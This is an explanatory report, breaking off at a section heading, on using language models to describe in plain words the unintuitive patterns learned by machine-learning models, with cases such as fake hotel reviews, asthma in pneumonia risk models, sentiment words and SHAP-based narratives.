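# Using language models to explain, in plain words, the unintuitive patterns that machine-learning models learn

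## Patterns that predict well but make no sense to people

A machine-learning model makes predictions from regularities in past examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. People would have guessed many of these regularities, such as the word "terrible" turning up in bad product reviews. Others predict well but puzzle people. Researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to explain the puzzling ones in plain words.

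Fake hotel reviews are a simple example. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and paid online workers wrote the other half about imagined stays. A simple classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) trained on four fifths of the reviews sorted 86.3% of the rest correctly. "Chicago" was one of the words that made it more likely to label a review deceptive.

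Someone who sees "Chicago" highlighted in a review learns that the word mattered, but little else. Every review in the collection is about a Chicago hotel, so the city's name ought to carry no information. The reader would want to know why people who never stayed at the hotel use the word more than guests do, and whether "Houston" would work as well for hotels in Houston. Lai and colleagues suggest that people who imagine a stay name the city, while real guests name specific places. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, suggest that fake reviews emphasize the brand by giving the hotel's full name, including the city. Both explanations sound reasonable, but neither can be inferred just from knowing that the word is predictive.

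In this report, a *pattern* is a regularity in the data that a model uses to predict. It is *unintuitive* if it predicts well on new data but people would not expect it or cannot make sense of it. The *explained model* is the model whose patterns need describing, and a *feature* is anything it computes with, such as a word or a patient's age. The *explainer* is the language model that describes those patterns, and a *description* is the plain sentence it writes.

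### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A medical case from the 1990s shows what can go wrong when nobody asks why a pattern holds. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to find as many pneumonia patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, where care costs less and people with mild illness are more comfortable. They had the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals. They used 9,847 of the records to build models by eight methods, and the other 4,352 to test how well each model predicted who would survive.

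One method produced rules, such as predicting low risk if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen level in the blood exceeds a certain value (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). On one of the project's datasets, the rule learner also found, unexpectedly, that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

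Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the researchers asked the doctors on the project about the model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. When they arrive with pneumonia, hospitals treat them as high-risk cases and often send them straight to intensive care. The treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

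Used as planned, the model would have led doctors to send low-risk patients home, and it counted asthma as lowering the risk. Patients with asthma would then have lost the treatment that had kept their death rate down.

The researchers could delete a bad rule. But they had also trained neural networks, which were the most accurate models but impossible for people to read, and they reasoned that the networks must have learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct for asthma but had no way to find out what other such patterns the networks contained, so they preferred logistic regression, a simpler method whose numbers a person can inspect and change. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer and equally readable type of model to the 14,199 records. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest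 pain that nobody had noticed the first time.

The accepted explanation for the pattern is based on the judgement of experienced doctors, not on a test, and it may be incomplete. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* reports that among patients with severe sepsis, a different disease from pneumonia, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of those without asthma. Both groups were in intensive care, so admission to intensive care cannot by itself explain the gap. However, only 125 patients had stable asthma, and the comparison does not overturn the doctors' explanation for pneumonia.

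Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to the way people usually tell this story. The researchers in the story trained their models to estimate how likely a patient was to survive with ordinary hospital care, but they wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. Changing the number for asthma does not fix that mismatch. Ambrosino and colleagues had acknowledged that their data covered only inpatients. They therefore had to assume that patients with a very low death rate in hospital would do no worse as outpatients, an assumption that fails for asthma.

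Another accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. *From algorithms to action* (2022) makes this point about cancer care. A model that learned from the old treatment policy will look accurate as long as doctors in the test keep treating patients as before, but it can do harm once doctors use it to choose treatments.

### What it means for a model to learn a pattern

Logistic regression is a simple model that learns a constant and a weight for each feature. To make a prediction, it adds the constant to the weights of the features that are present and converts the total *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). About one in ten of the pneumonia patients died, which corresponds to a total of roughly −2.2. If the weight for asthma were −0.5, an otherwise average patient with asthma would have a total of −2.7, and the predicted risk of death would fall from about 10% to about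 6%.

Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. Patterns that come from the biology of a disease and patterns that come from a hospital's practices both improve the fit, and, as Lasko and colleagues stress, training does not distinguish between them.

A model relies on a pattern if the pattern affects its output. One can check this with a *counterfactual*, an input changed in one respect. For example, one can change asthma from "yes" to "no" in a patient's record, keep everything else the same, and see whether the predicted risk changes. The data can also contain a pattern that the model doesn't rely on, for instance because other features already provide the same information.

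Overfitting is a different problem, in which a model depends on coincidences in its training examples that do not recur. The usual safeguard is to test the model on *held-out data*, examples that the researchers keep back from training. The 2015 pneumonia model probably contains a small case of overfitting. Its risk curve for age drops after 100, but Caruana and colleagues doubt that the drop is real, because very few patients were 95 or older and the margins of error are wide enough to allow a flat line. The asthma pattern, by contrast, appeared in several kinds of model, and the doctors could explain it. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines unintuitive features in product reviews and includes only those that still predict on test data.

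Passing such a test shows that a pattern holds in data gathered the same way, but the pattern may not hold elsewhere. For example, the word "Chicago" can be a reliable clue in reviews of Chicago hotels but worthless in reviews of Los Angeles hotels.

### Why a real pattern can look odd

Some odd patterns are accidents of data collection. Lasko and colleagues describe a dataset in which the mostly positive cases come from one source and the mostly negative ones from another. Patients are numbered consecutively from one source to the next, so a low number predicts the disease. The pattern will hold for held-out cases from the same dataset but will be useless at another hospital. The pneumonia records contain a milder example: the 2015 model predicted lower risk for patients who had no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can point to kidney damage, presumably because doctors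 do not order the test for people who look healthy.

In other cases a hidden common cause produces both the feature and the outcome. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model of cardiovascular disease built on the records of more than 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the risk of disease, so the lower prediction doesn't mean she would be safer without it.

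The asthma case is similar, but there the missing factor is a *mediator*, meaning that it sits on the path between a cause and its effect. Asthma leads to prompt treatment, and the treatment leads to survival. The difference matters to anyone who means to act on the prediction, because sending the patient home removes the treatment that kept the risk low.

A pattern can also seem odd because the model receives words without their context. The classifiers of Qu, Arguello and Wang treated each word separately and ignored word order. They learned to treat "problems" as a sign of a positive review and, for car products, "fit" as a sign of a negative one. Both patterns make sense in context. Pleased customers write "no problems", but they seldom mention that a part fitted, because they expect it to, so "fit" appears mostly in reviews of parts that did not.

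The hardest patterns to describe are those for which people have no concept. Lai and colleagues distinguish *emulating*, where a model copies a judgement that people already make well, such as naming the object in a photograph, from *discovering*, where the data record what happened in the world and the model may pick up patterns that nobody knows. One would expect to find patterns without names when discovering. Image classifiers show some of the difficulty of describing patterns. They work from pixels, and a person can learn nothing about the decision from a single pixel, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. It is hard to give a short example of a pattern without a name, because any example that fits in a sentence can already be expressed in existing words.

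A pattern may be odd for more than one of these reasons. "Chicago" is odd partly because the word appears without its context and partly because of how the data was collected. All the hotels were in one city, and paid workers made up the fake reviews.

### One sentence, three claims

"Asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia" can be a claim about the data, the model or the world. As a claim about the data, it means that patients with asthma died less often in these hospital records. As a claim about the model, it means that the program predicts a lower risk when the record shows asthma. As a claim about the world, it means that asthma protects people who have pneumonia, so the same person would be in greater danger without asthma.

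The claim about the data was true. The claim about the model was true of the rule learner, whose rule anyone could read. For the neural networks it was an inference, and Caruana says only that the team was "pretty sure". The claim about the world was false, and a doctor who relied on it to decide whom to send home would have put patients in danger. If someone sets the weight for asthma in the logistic regression to zero, the claim about the model becomes false, but the claim about the data stays true because the records have not changed.

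Which claim matters depends on what a person wants to do. Caruana observes that an insurer setting money aside for future care can use the asthma pattern as it stands, because the insurer wants to know what will happen under ordinary treatment. A doctor deciding whom to admit needs a claim about the world, but researchers define the relevant quantity differently. Lasko and colleagues define it as the chance of survival at home. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) defines it as the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care. These definitions could give different numbers for the same patient.

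People easily mistake an association for an effect. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* combines Spanish studies of COVID-19 and finds that the odds of death were 22% lower among patients with asthma. In the next sentence, the paper states that asthma reduces the risk of death by 22%, which turns an association into an effect and odds into risk. Van Geloven and colleagues report a similar mistake with larger stakes. A British model gave smokers a lower hazard of death from COVID-19, and although its makers warned against reading it causally, policy-makers concluded that smoking protects. France almost left smokers out of its shielding measures.

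### Faithful, plausible, intelligible, useful

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a description reflects what the explained model does. "This model lowers its estimate of risk for patients with asthma" is faithful to the rule learner but not to a copy with the asthma rule deleted, even though the hospital records still show the pattern.

*Plausibility* is the degree to which a description sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Qu, Arguello and Wang cite an experiment by Schuff and colleagues, who highlighted random words in reviews and presented them as important. Participants made up reasons why those words mattered, and the reasons made sense to them even though no model had picked the words.

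*Intelligibility* is the degree to which a reader can understand a description and apply it to new cases. For example, "People who invent a stay name the city, and real guests name the street" is intelligible because a reader can use it to judge whether a review of a Houston hotel is fake. The reader can't apply "The word 'Chicago' has a large positive weight" to that review.

*Usefulness* is the measured improvement in a reader's decisions or predictions. If people sort 55% of reviews correctly on their own and 62% with a description, the description's usefulness is seven percentage points. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) regard improvement in a real setting as the ideal test of an explanation. They give little weight to people's opinions of it, because an explanation that people rate highly may not improve their results.

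### Why researchers turned to language models

Older methods mostly identify which features matter without explaining why. Feature attribution, a popular family of these methods, scores each feature by its influence on a prediction. People still have to supply the reason, as doctors did in the pneumonia project. Lai and colleagues rewrote findings from scientific papers as guidelines for spotting fake reviews. This work requires people who know the field, and they have to repeat it for each new set of patterns.

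A language model can suggest a reason, in plain words, for any pattern it is given. Singh and colleagues expect this to let people understand larger and more complex patterns than earlier methods could convey, but they put hallucination, meaning incorrect or baseless explanation, first among the difficulties. Asked why the word "Chicago" goes with the label "deceptive", a language model can give a fluent reason whether or not it is the right one. Qu and colleagues, in their work on hotel reviews, therefore treat each reason as a hypothesis and test it against the data.

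## Deciding which patterns need an explanation

A classifier of product reviews learns weights for thousands of words, and most of them, like the weight for "terrible", need no explanation. Before asking an explainer for descriptions, a researcher has to find the patterns worth describing. This takes four steps:

1. Confirm that the pattern holds on held-out data.
2. Remove the feature and confirm that the explained model does worse without it.
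3. Estimate whether people would find the pattern odd.
4. Collect the evidence that an explanation has to account for.

The checks on held-out data and on removal come first, so that nobody asks the explainer to account for a coincidence. Qu and colleagues followed all four steps in their 2024 study of Amazon reviews, which is the source of the "problems" and "fit" examples, and then tested the results on 300 people.

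### Checking that the pattern is real and that the model needs it

Qu and colleagues trained five logistic regression classifiers to tell positive reviews from negative ones, one each for automotive products, electronics, pet supplies, home and kitchen goods, and sports and outdoor gear. They counted one-star reviews as negative and five-star reviews as positive, and left out the rest. They trained each classifier on 200,000 reviews, half of them positive, and tested it on 10,000 others. All five reached an F1 score of at least 0.90. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive reviews that it finds. When the two classes are equally large, a score of 0.90 means the classifier is right about nine times in ten.

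Before training, the researchers removed very common words such as "the". Standard lists of such words include "no", so the classifier may receive only "problems" where a customer wrote "no problems".

From each classifier the researchers took the 200 words with the highest weights, which count most strongly toward "positive", and the 200 with the lowest, which count most strongly toward "negative". A good F1 score is evidence about the classifier as a whole, but part of any one word's weight could still be due to chance. A simple check is to count how many positive and negative held-out reviews contain the word. In a made-up example, if "problems" appears in 150 positive reviews and 90 negative ones, the pattern has recurred. This is only a first check, because a weight reflects what a word adds to the other words in the review, so a word can have a positive weight and still appear equally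 often in good and bad reviews.

For the main part of their experiment, Qu and colleagues kept a word only if removing it from the model caused a statistically significant drop in performance. Suppose that after removing the word "problems", a classifier misclassifies 30 held-out reviews that it used to get right but corrects 12 of its earlier mistakes. If the word made no difference, the two numbers should be about equal, and chance would produce a gap this wide less than one time in a hundred. Testing hundreds of words will produce a few such gaps by chance, so the standard has to be stricter when there are many tests.

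Deleting a word from the reviews given to a trained model shows whether that model relies on it, while training a new model without the word shows whether it carries information that the other words lack. For example, "refund" and "returned" probably occur in many of the same reviews. If a researcher drops "refund" and retrains, the new model may rely more on "returned" and perform almost as well, even though the original model relied on both words. Deleting words from the input is therefore the more direct test for describing an existing model.

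### Estimating whether people would find the pattern odd

Asking people about every predictive word would take a lot of work, so Qu and colleagues used a language model to estimate what people would answer. They chose BART, a 2020 model that can give the probability that one piece of text follows from another. It can therefore be used as a *zero-shot classifier*, which sorts items into categories without training examples for the task. For each word *w*, the researchers used the sentence "In Amazon reviews of [CATEGORY] products, word w is", followed by "positive" or "negative". They write the probability of "positive" as P_z(positive | *w*). Since there are only two options, P_z(negative | *w*) is 1 minus that number.

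The researchers defined a pattern as odd when P_z and the direction of the classifier's weight did not match, using thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. P_z alone does not measure oddness, because a word like "problems" sounds negative whatever the classifier has learned about it.

| P_z(positive) | The classifier counts the word as positive | The classifier counts the word as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Contradicts intuition | Expected |
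| 0.2 to 0.8 | Unclear to people | Unclear to people |
| Above 0.8 | Expected | Contradicts intuition |

Suppose BART gives "problems" a value of 0.07. The classifier's weight for the word is positive, so the word belongs in the top left cell and needs an explanation. If the weight were negative, the word would not need one. With a value of 0.35, the word would still need an explanation, because people would have no firm expectation either way. "Great", with a value of perhaps 0.98 and a positive weight, needs no explanation. The rule discards only words that BART places firmly on the same side as the classifier.

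The researchers then checked the estimate against people. Each of the 300 participants looked at ten words and said, from intuition alone, whether each was more likely to convey a positive or a negative sentiment, or that they were not sure. Five people judged each word, and Qu and colleagues turned their answers into a score:

P_u(positive | *w*) = (number answering "positive" + 0.5 × number answering "not sure") / 5

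If one person answers "positive", one is not sure and three answer "negative", the score is 1.5/5, or 0.3. Across 600 words, the correlation between this score and BART's estimate was 0.91, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

This is strong support for using BART to rank words, but weaker support for the two thresholds. The researchers picked the 600 words to cover the whole range from obvious to odd, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. A correlation also stays the same if one set of scores is consistently too low, so it does not show how many words fall on the correct side of 0.2 or 0.8. A human score of 0.5 can mean either that all five people were unsure or that two answered "positive", two answered "negative" and one was unsure. In the second case, some readers already expect the pattern and others expect the opposite.

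### Newer language models as stand-ins for human intuition

BART is older than ChatGPT and much less capable than current models. Researchers have since compared newer models with human raters on related tasks, but none of the comparisons below repeats the test on predictive words.

The results are best for the kind of judgement that review classifiers require. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had GPT-4o rate words that people had already rated. Its average ratings correlated with human ones at 0.90 for valence (how pleasant a word is) and 0.79 for arousal (how exciting it is). The researchers ran the model twenty times to simulate twenty participants, but the ratings varied less between runs than they do between people. A model may therefore estimate the average reader's judgement well without showing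 where readers disagree.

Other qualities of words are harder to estimate. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) compares several models with human ratings and finds closer agreement on valence (pleasantness), arousal and concreteness than on gender and dominance. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) collected ratings of more than 100,000 words on 14 scales from ten models whose weights are public. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its idiosyncratic ratings of particular words. These idiosyncrasies made up 4.8% of the variation in ratings for valence but 34% for association with gender. Overall agreement with people was moderate, with average correlations between 0.48 and 0.67. For all ten models and all 14 scales, averaging several randomly sampled answers came slightly closer to human ratings than taking the model's most likely answer.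 Someone who needs such an estimate would do well to average repeated samples, and to use more than one model for anything other than valence.

Predicting how a group's answers will divide is harder than predicting an average rating. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict the share of people choosing each option in 20 collections of survey questions, moral dilemmas and other tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming all options are equally popular and 100 is a perfect prediction. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people differ. Scores rose with model size and with performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models would probably do better.

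How a language model is asked to identify surprising findings also matters. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset and tests them by running code. It asks a language model whether each hypothesis is true, several times without the test results and several times with them. If the average answer crosses the midpoint between true and false, the system counts the finding as surprising. Three people with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field judged each hypothesis, and about 67% of the findings selected this way also surprised people. The figure was 11% when the system instead asked the model directly whether a finding was surprising.

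Asking a language model to predict a pattern and comparing its answer with the data therefore works better than asking it directly whether the pattern is odd. The method for product reviews already does this. BART only estimates which sentiment a word conveys, and the method identifies odd patterns by comparing those estimates with the classifier.

### Collecting the evidence an explanation must account for

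Once a word has passed the checks, the explainer and the reader need evidence of how people use it. Qu and colleagues prepared three kinds from the training reviews. They made a pie chart showing the share of positive and negative reviews among those containing the word. From the same reviews, they drew 25 positive and 25 negative ones at random. They also wrote an algorithm that finds short phrases in which the word's sentiment becomes clear.

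A positive review might contain the sentence "Changed the filter and no more problems". The algorithm starts from "problems" and adds neighbouring words, up to five on either side. For each phrase, it gets P_z(positive | phrase) from BART. The values might be 0.07 for "problems", 0.04 for "more problems" and 0.93 for "no more problems". The algorithm keeps the shortest phrase with a value above 0.8, which here is "no more problems". It repeats this for every positive review that contains "problems", then searches the negative reviews for phrases that BART rates as clearly negative.

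Many of the resulting phrases mean nearly the same thing, so the algorithm picks the most frequent one first, then picks others that are both frequent and different in meaning from those already picked. It compares meanings using a second language model, which turns each phrase into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar phrases. For "problems", the positive phrases included "no more problems" and "without any problems", and the negative ones included "problems with" and "problems since". Participants saw up to five phrases for each sentiment, with three sample reviews for each phrase.

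The phrases restore context that the classifier never received, but they don't fully explain the weight it learned. "Problems with" is as natural in a bad review as "no problems" is in a good one, so an explanation also has to account for why the positive uses are more common in this collection, which requires counts. The algorithm also depends on BART's classification of tone. If BART can't classify a phrase as positive or negative, the search will miss it, even if the phrase contributes heavily to the weight.

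"Fit" is harder still, because half of its explanation concerns reviews that don't contain the word. A phrase search can find complaints that a part did not fit, but searching for "fit" can't find the satisfied customers who never mention it. To test this half, a researcher would have to sample positive reviews without the word and see how often they say in other terms that the part fitted.

The evidence should also come from the same data as the pattern. Qu and colleagues found that "minutes" predicts a positive review for automotive products and a negative one for pet products. Car owners write that a part took five minutes to install, whereas pet owners write that a product broke within minutes. A description based on car reviews would be fluent but wrong for the pet classifier.

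### What readers did with the evidence

The same 300 people then took part in the main experiment. Qu and colleagues divided them into six groups of 50. One group got no help. Three groups got a single tool (the sample reviews, the phrases or the pie chart), and two got the pie chart with either the reviews or the phrases.

Each participant assessed four unintuitive words from one product category. For each word, they set a slider between very negative and very positive, with no neutral point. They then listed situations in which a reviewer might use the word in that sense, and said whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. The right answer to the last question was always yes, because every word had passed the removal test, but participants did not know that.

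Without tools, participants chose the classifier's direction 50% of the time. In only 25% of their answers did they both choose that direction and accept the word as strong evidence. The table shows which tools produced a statistically significant improvement over no tools.

| Tools | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as evidence | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample reviews | No | Yes | Yes |
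| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sample reviews and pie chart | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and pie chart | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People who had only the pie chart gave more correct answers than people without tools, but they did not list more valid situations or rate the system as significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. We would expect this if they read the answer off the chart, because someone who sees a mostly positive chart can answer "positive" without learning why. Qu and colleagues warn that counts alone may lead people to accept that a model is doing the right thing without understanding why.

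Both combinations improved people's ratings of how well they understood the system, how helpful it was and how much they trusted it. Only the phrases with the pie chart produced significant gains on all three measures in the table. No set of tools raised people's confidence, which stayed near the middle of the scale. Reading whole reviews was the only condition that significantly lengthened the total time per word, and it did not help people choose the right direction.

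Qu and colleagues take the 50% score without tools as confirmation that BART had selected unintuitive words, but the score only partly supports this. If every word had contradicted intuition as "problems" does, people who followed their intuition should have scored well below 50%. But the selection also included unclear words, and half the words in each set of four predicted a positive review, so someone who answered "negative" every time would also have scored 50%. The average does not distinguish between these possibilities. The second measure also needs careful interpretation because it requires the right direction, so a tool that helps people with the direction will raise it even if their view of the evidence stays the same.

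Participants wrote down 3,447 situations, of which 3,030 were simply examples of the word in use. Only 56 were about why a customer would bother to mention something, such as "people don't tend to be happy if something just works." That kind of reasoning explains "fit", so a language model that proposes such reasons would add something that readers mostly do not come up with by themselves.

### Patterns that the estimate misses

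BART's estimate represents an average shopper's view, which suits product reviews but not hospital records. A layperson might see nothing odd in the asthma rule from the pneumonia project, but a doctor would question it. Conversely, the lower predicted risk for patients with no recorded blood urea nitrogen may puzzle a layperson but not a doctor.

It is uncertain whether a language model can take the expert's place. In *AutoDiscovery*, the model's surprise agreed with people's to about the same degree whether the raters knew the dataset's subject slightly or well (0.64 for low familiarity and 0.62 for high). But the raters judged their own familiarity, and the study recruited them for their technical degrees, not for expertise in the subject. Agarwal and colleagues call the model's surprise only a proxy for novelty to humans. In *SimBench*, Hu and colleagues found that models had particular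 trouble predicting the answers of specific groups, especially religious and ideological ones. Telling a model to answer as a lung specialist may therefore not be enough. It is safer to have a few specialists judge a sample of patterns and then compare their answers with the model's, as the review study did with shoppers.

What a reader finds odd also changes as they learn more. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed experts in neuroscience and social science findings from the *AutoDiscovery* system, along with related earlier results. The experts thought the earlier results were informative for 13 of 44 supposedly surprising findings in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science, so those findings may not have been real surprises. When the researchers included related earlier results in the prompt, the number of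 findings that counted as surprising to the language model fell by about 37%. Similarly, a reader who has learned that "problems" is positive because of "no problems" will hardly be puzzled if "issues" is positive too, so it would make sense to explain such words together.

Some patterns match people's expectations and still mislead them. For example, the New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease links blood pressure medication with higher risk. Most people would find this link natural, so a search for unintuitive patterns would miss it, even though readers could wrongly conclude that the drug raises the risk. Such a search therefore doesn't replace asking what a model's ordinary-looking patterns mean.

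The estimate is also less useful when people have few expectations. Most people have some idea whether "problems" is good or bad, but hardly any idea whether "Chicago", "room" or "lobby" points to a fake hotel review. A language model that imitated people well would give values near 0.5 for most words, and nearly every predictive word would count as unintuitive. Qu and colleagues list detecting deception, toxicity and sarcasm among the tasks that may need new tools. For fake reviews, a researcher would have to choose which words to explain mainly by how much the classifier's performance drops without them.

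## Explaining models built on named variables

Many models work on tables rather than text, with named columns such as age and blood pressure in a hospital's data or income and savings in a bank's. A reader can tell from the names what each feature is, but not how the model uses it. Researchers have given explainers that information as scores for a single prediction, curves for the whole model, and examples of the model's inputs and outputs.

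### Dividing a prediction among its variables

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is one of the most popular feature attribution methods. It gives each variable a share of a prediction, using a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among members who contribute unequally.

Suppose a bank's model estimates the risk that a borrower will default. An applicant has a low income, one missed payment in the past year, and an existing loan from the same bank. The model's average prediction across all applicants is 20%, but for this applicant it is 38%. To divide up the difference of 18 points, SHAP needs the average prediction when only some of the three facts are fixed and the others vary as they do among other applicants. In this made-up example, the averages are:

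| Facts held fixed | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Low income | 26% |
| Missed payment | 30% |
| Existing loan | 16% |
| Low income, missed payment | 42% |
| Low income, existing loan | 22% |
| Missed payment, existing loan | 26% |
| All three | 38% |

Write v(S) for the average prediction when the set of facts S is fixed. With n variables in total, the share of variable i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

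The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of variables in the set. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins the set. The first is a weight, chosen so that the result equals the average change over every order in which one could add the facts. With three variables, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the other variables, and 1/6 when it contains one of them. The share for low income is therefore

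(1/3)(26 − 20) + (1/6)(42 − 30) + (1/6)(22 − 16) + (1/3)(38 − 26) = 9

The same calculation gives 13 for the missed payment and −4 for the existing loan. The shares add up to the output: 20 + 9 + 13 − 4 = 38.

Income's 9-point share is an average of unequal effects. Low income adds 6 points when the missed payment isn't held fixed and 12 points when it is, because the model predicts an especially high risk for the combination. If the income varied as it does among other applicants and the other two facts stayed the same, the average prediction would fall by 12 points, from 38% to 26%. It would therefore be wrong to write that the applicant's risk would be 9 points lower with a typical income.

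### From numbers to prose

The explainer usually receives these numbers and not the model itself. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program computes the SHAP values for one prediction, ranks them by size, and puts the largest into a prompt with background information. For the loan applicant, a correct restatement would be: "The model estimates a 38% risk of default, compared with an average of 20%. The missed payment adds 13 points and the low income adds 9, while the existing loan takes off 4."

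The explainer can go wrong in several ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong sign | "The existing loan raises the predicted risk." |
| Wrong rank | "Low income matters most." |
| Wrong value | "The applicant missed three payments." |
| Added reason | "The existing loan lowers the risk because the applicant has shown that she can repay." |

Anyone who has the list of numbers can use it to catch a wrong sign, rank or value, but not to check an added reason. The model had data only on whether the applicant has a loan, not on how well she has repaid it. The bank may have turned away its weakest applicants the first time, so that people with existing loans are a selected group. That reason would fit the −4 equally well, and if it is right, the pattern could disappear once the bank lends more freely. As with asthma and pneumonia, the reason matters to anyone who plans to change the practice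 that produced the data.

*How good is my story?* (2024) automates part of this check. One language model writes the text, and a second extracts its claims for comparison with the SHAP table. For assumptions that can't be checked against the table, the paper explores measures such as perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Low perplexity is at best evidence that an explanation is plausible, so it is a poor guide to unintuitive patterns, whose true explanations may well sound strange.

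### Stories that people find convincing

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short stories, called SHAPstories. The general method, XAIstories, can also start from other kinds of explanation. The models being explained predicted whether a football team would have the man of the match, whether a student would pass mathematics, and whether a loan applicant was creditworthy. The prompt described the data, explained SHAP, and gave the prediction, whether it was correct, and a table of each feature's value and SHAP value. GPT-4 then had to use the features with the largest SHAP values to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made the prediction.

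Asking a language model for a plausible story encourages it to add reasons. In the story about a student who failed, for example, poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". The model being explained had a health rating but no information about the student's focus.

In a sample of the general public, 66 people found the stories convincing 93.2% of the time, compared with 77.8% for 36 data scientists. These figures measure only how plausible the stories seemed, and five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct. The published loan story also wrongly says that the applicant lives in "their own house", although the table of inputs lists the housing as rented. Martens and colleagues used GPT-4's first response rather than picking the best of several, but one example can't show how common such errors were.

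The same study included a version for image classifiers, which used counterfactuals instead of SHAP values. In one example, a classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and blurring a cloud in the picture changed its answer. GPT-4 was told about the cloud and suggested that it might resemble the trail of a launch. The 82 participants rated such stories at least as convincing as their own explanations in 75.4% of cases. The figure was still 66.8% when GPT-4 wrote stories without being told which part of the image mattered, so a story can apparently convince people even when it is based on little evidence about the model.

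Another 68 people answered questions about loan decisions, using stories for half the questions and SHAP plots for the other half. They picked the best one-sentence summary 83.8% of the time with stories and 33.8% with plots. Part of this gap may come from the prompt, which told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary. When asked how a change in two features would affect the model's decision, people were right 64.7% of the time with stories and 48.5% with plots. When asked which statement matched the explanation, they showed a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results concern understanding and don't show whether such prose improves decisions.

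### Checking the prose automatically

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that requires less invention from the language model. Its Narrator, based on GPT-4o, receives a list of feature names, values and SHAP contributions, a note on how to read the list, and a sentence about what the model being explained predicts. It then turns the list into readable prose. Users can add a few hand-written examples to set the style. A separate GPT-4o prompt, the Grader, scores the result for accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a formula scores its length.

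To develop the accuracy check, Zytek and colleagues wrote 50 test texts, some with deliberate errors. With a simple prompt, the Grader regularly missed wrong signs when the values were correct, so the researchers added an instruction to check the direction of each contribution. The final version matched the human labels on 48 of the 50 texts. It accepted one of the 16 inaccurate texts and rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. The researchers had revised the prompt until it did well on these same texts, so the 96% agreement probably overstates how well it would do on new ones.

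When the Narrator was given no examples, its texts scored 4 out of 4 for accuracy and completeness but only 0.85 for conciseness. Five hand-written examples raised conciseness to 3.67 but lowered accuracy to 3.11. The best overall result came from combining one hand-written example with three machine-written ones that had already passed the Grader, which scored 3.8 for accuracy and at least 3.7 on each of the other measures.

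Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the Grader. One style of describing suspicious PDF files scored zero for accuracy, perhaps because the texts used phrases such as "larger file size" and the Grader had no information about typical sizes. In another case, the Narrator correctly reported that, according to the SHAP values, a lack of odour made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous, but the Grader marked this as wrong. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about a dangerous subject. It may also have drawn on prior knowledge, since most odourless mushrooms in this widely used dataset are edible. If so, automatic graders may be least reliable on unintuitive patterns, because correct descriptions of them conflict with what the grader has already learned.

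Explingo also measures accuracy only against the SHAP values. An explanation can match them perfectly and still leave out how the model combines variables, such as when it assigns extra risk to someone with both a low income and a missed payment.

### Models whose curves can be read one at a time

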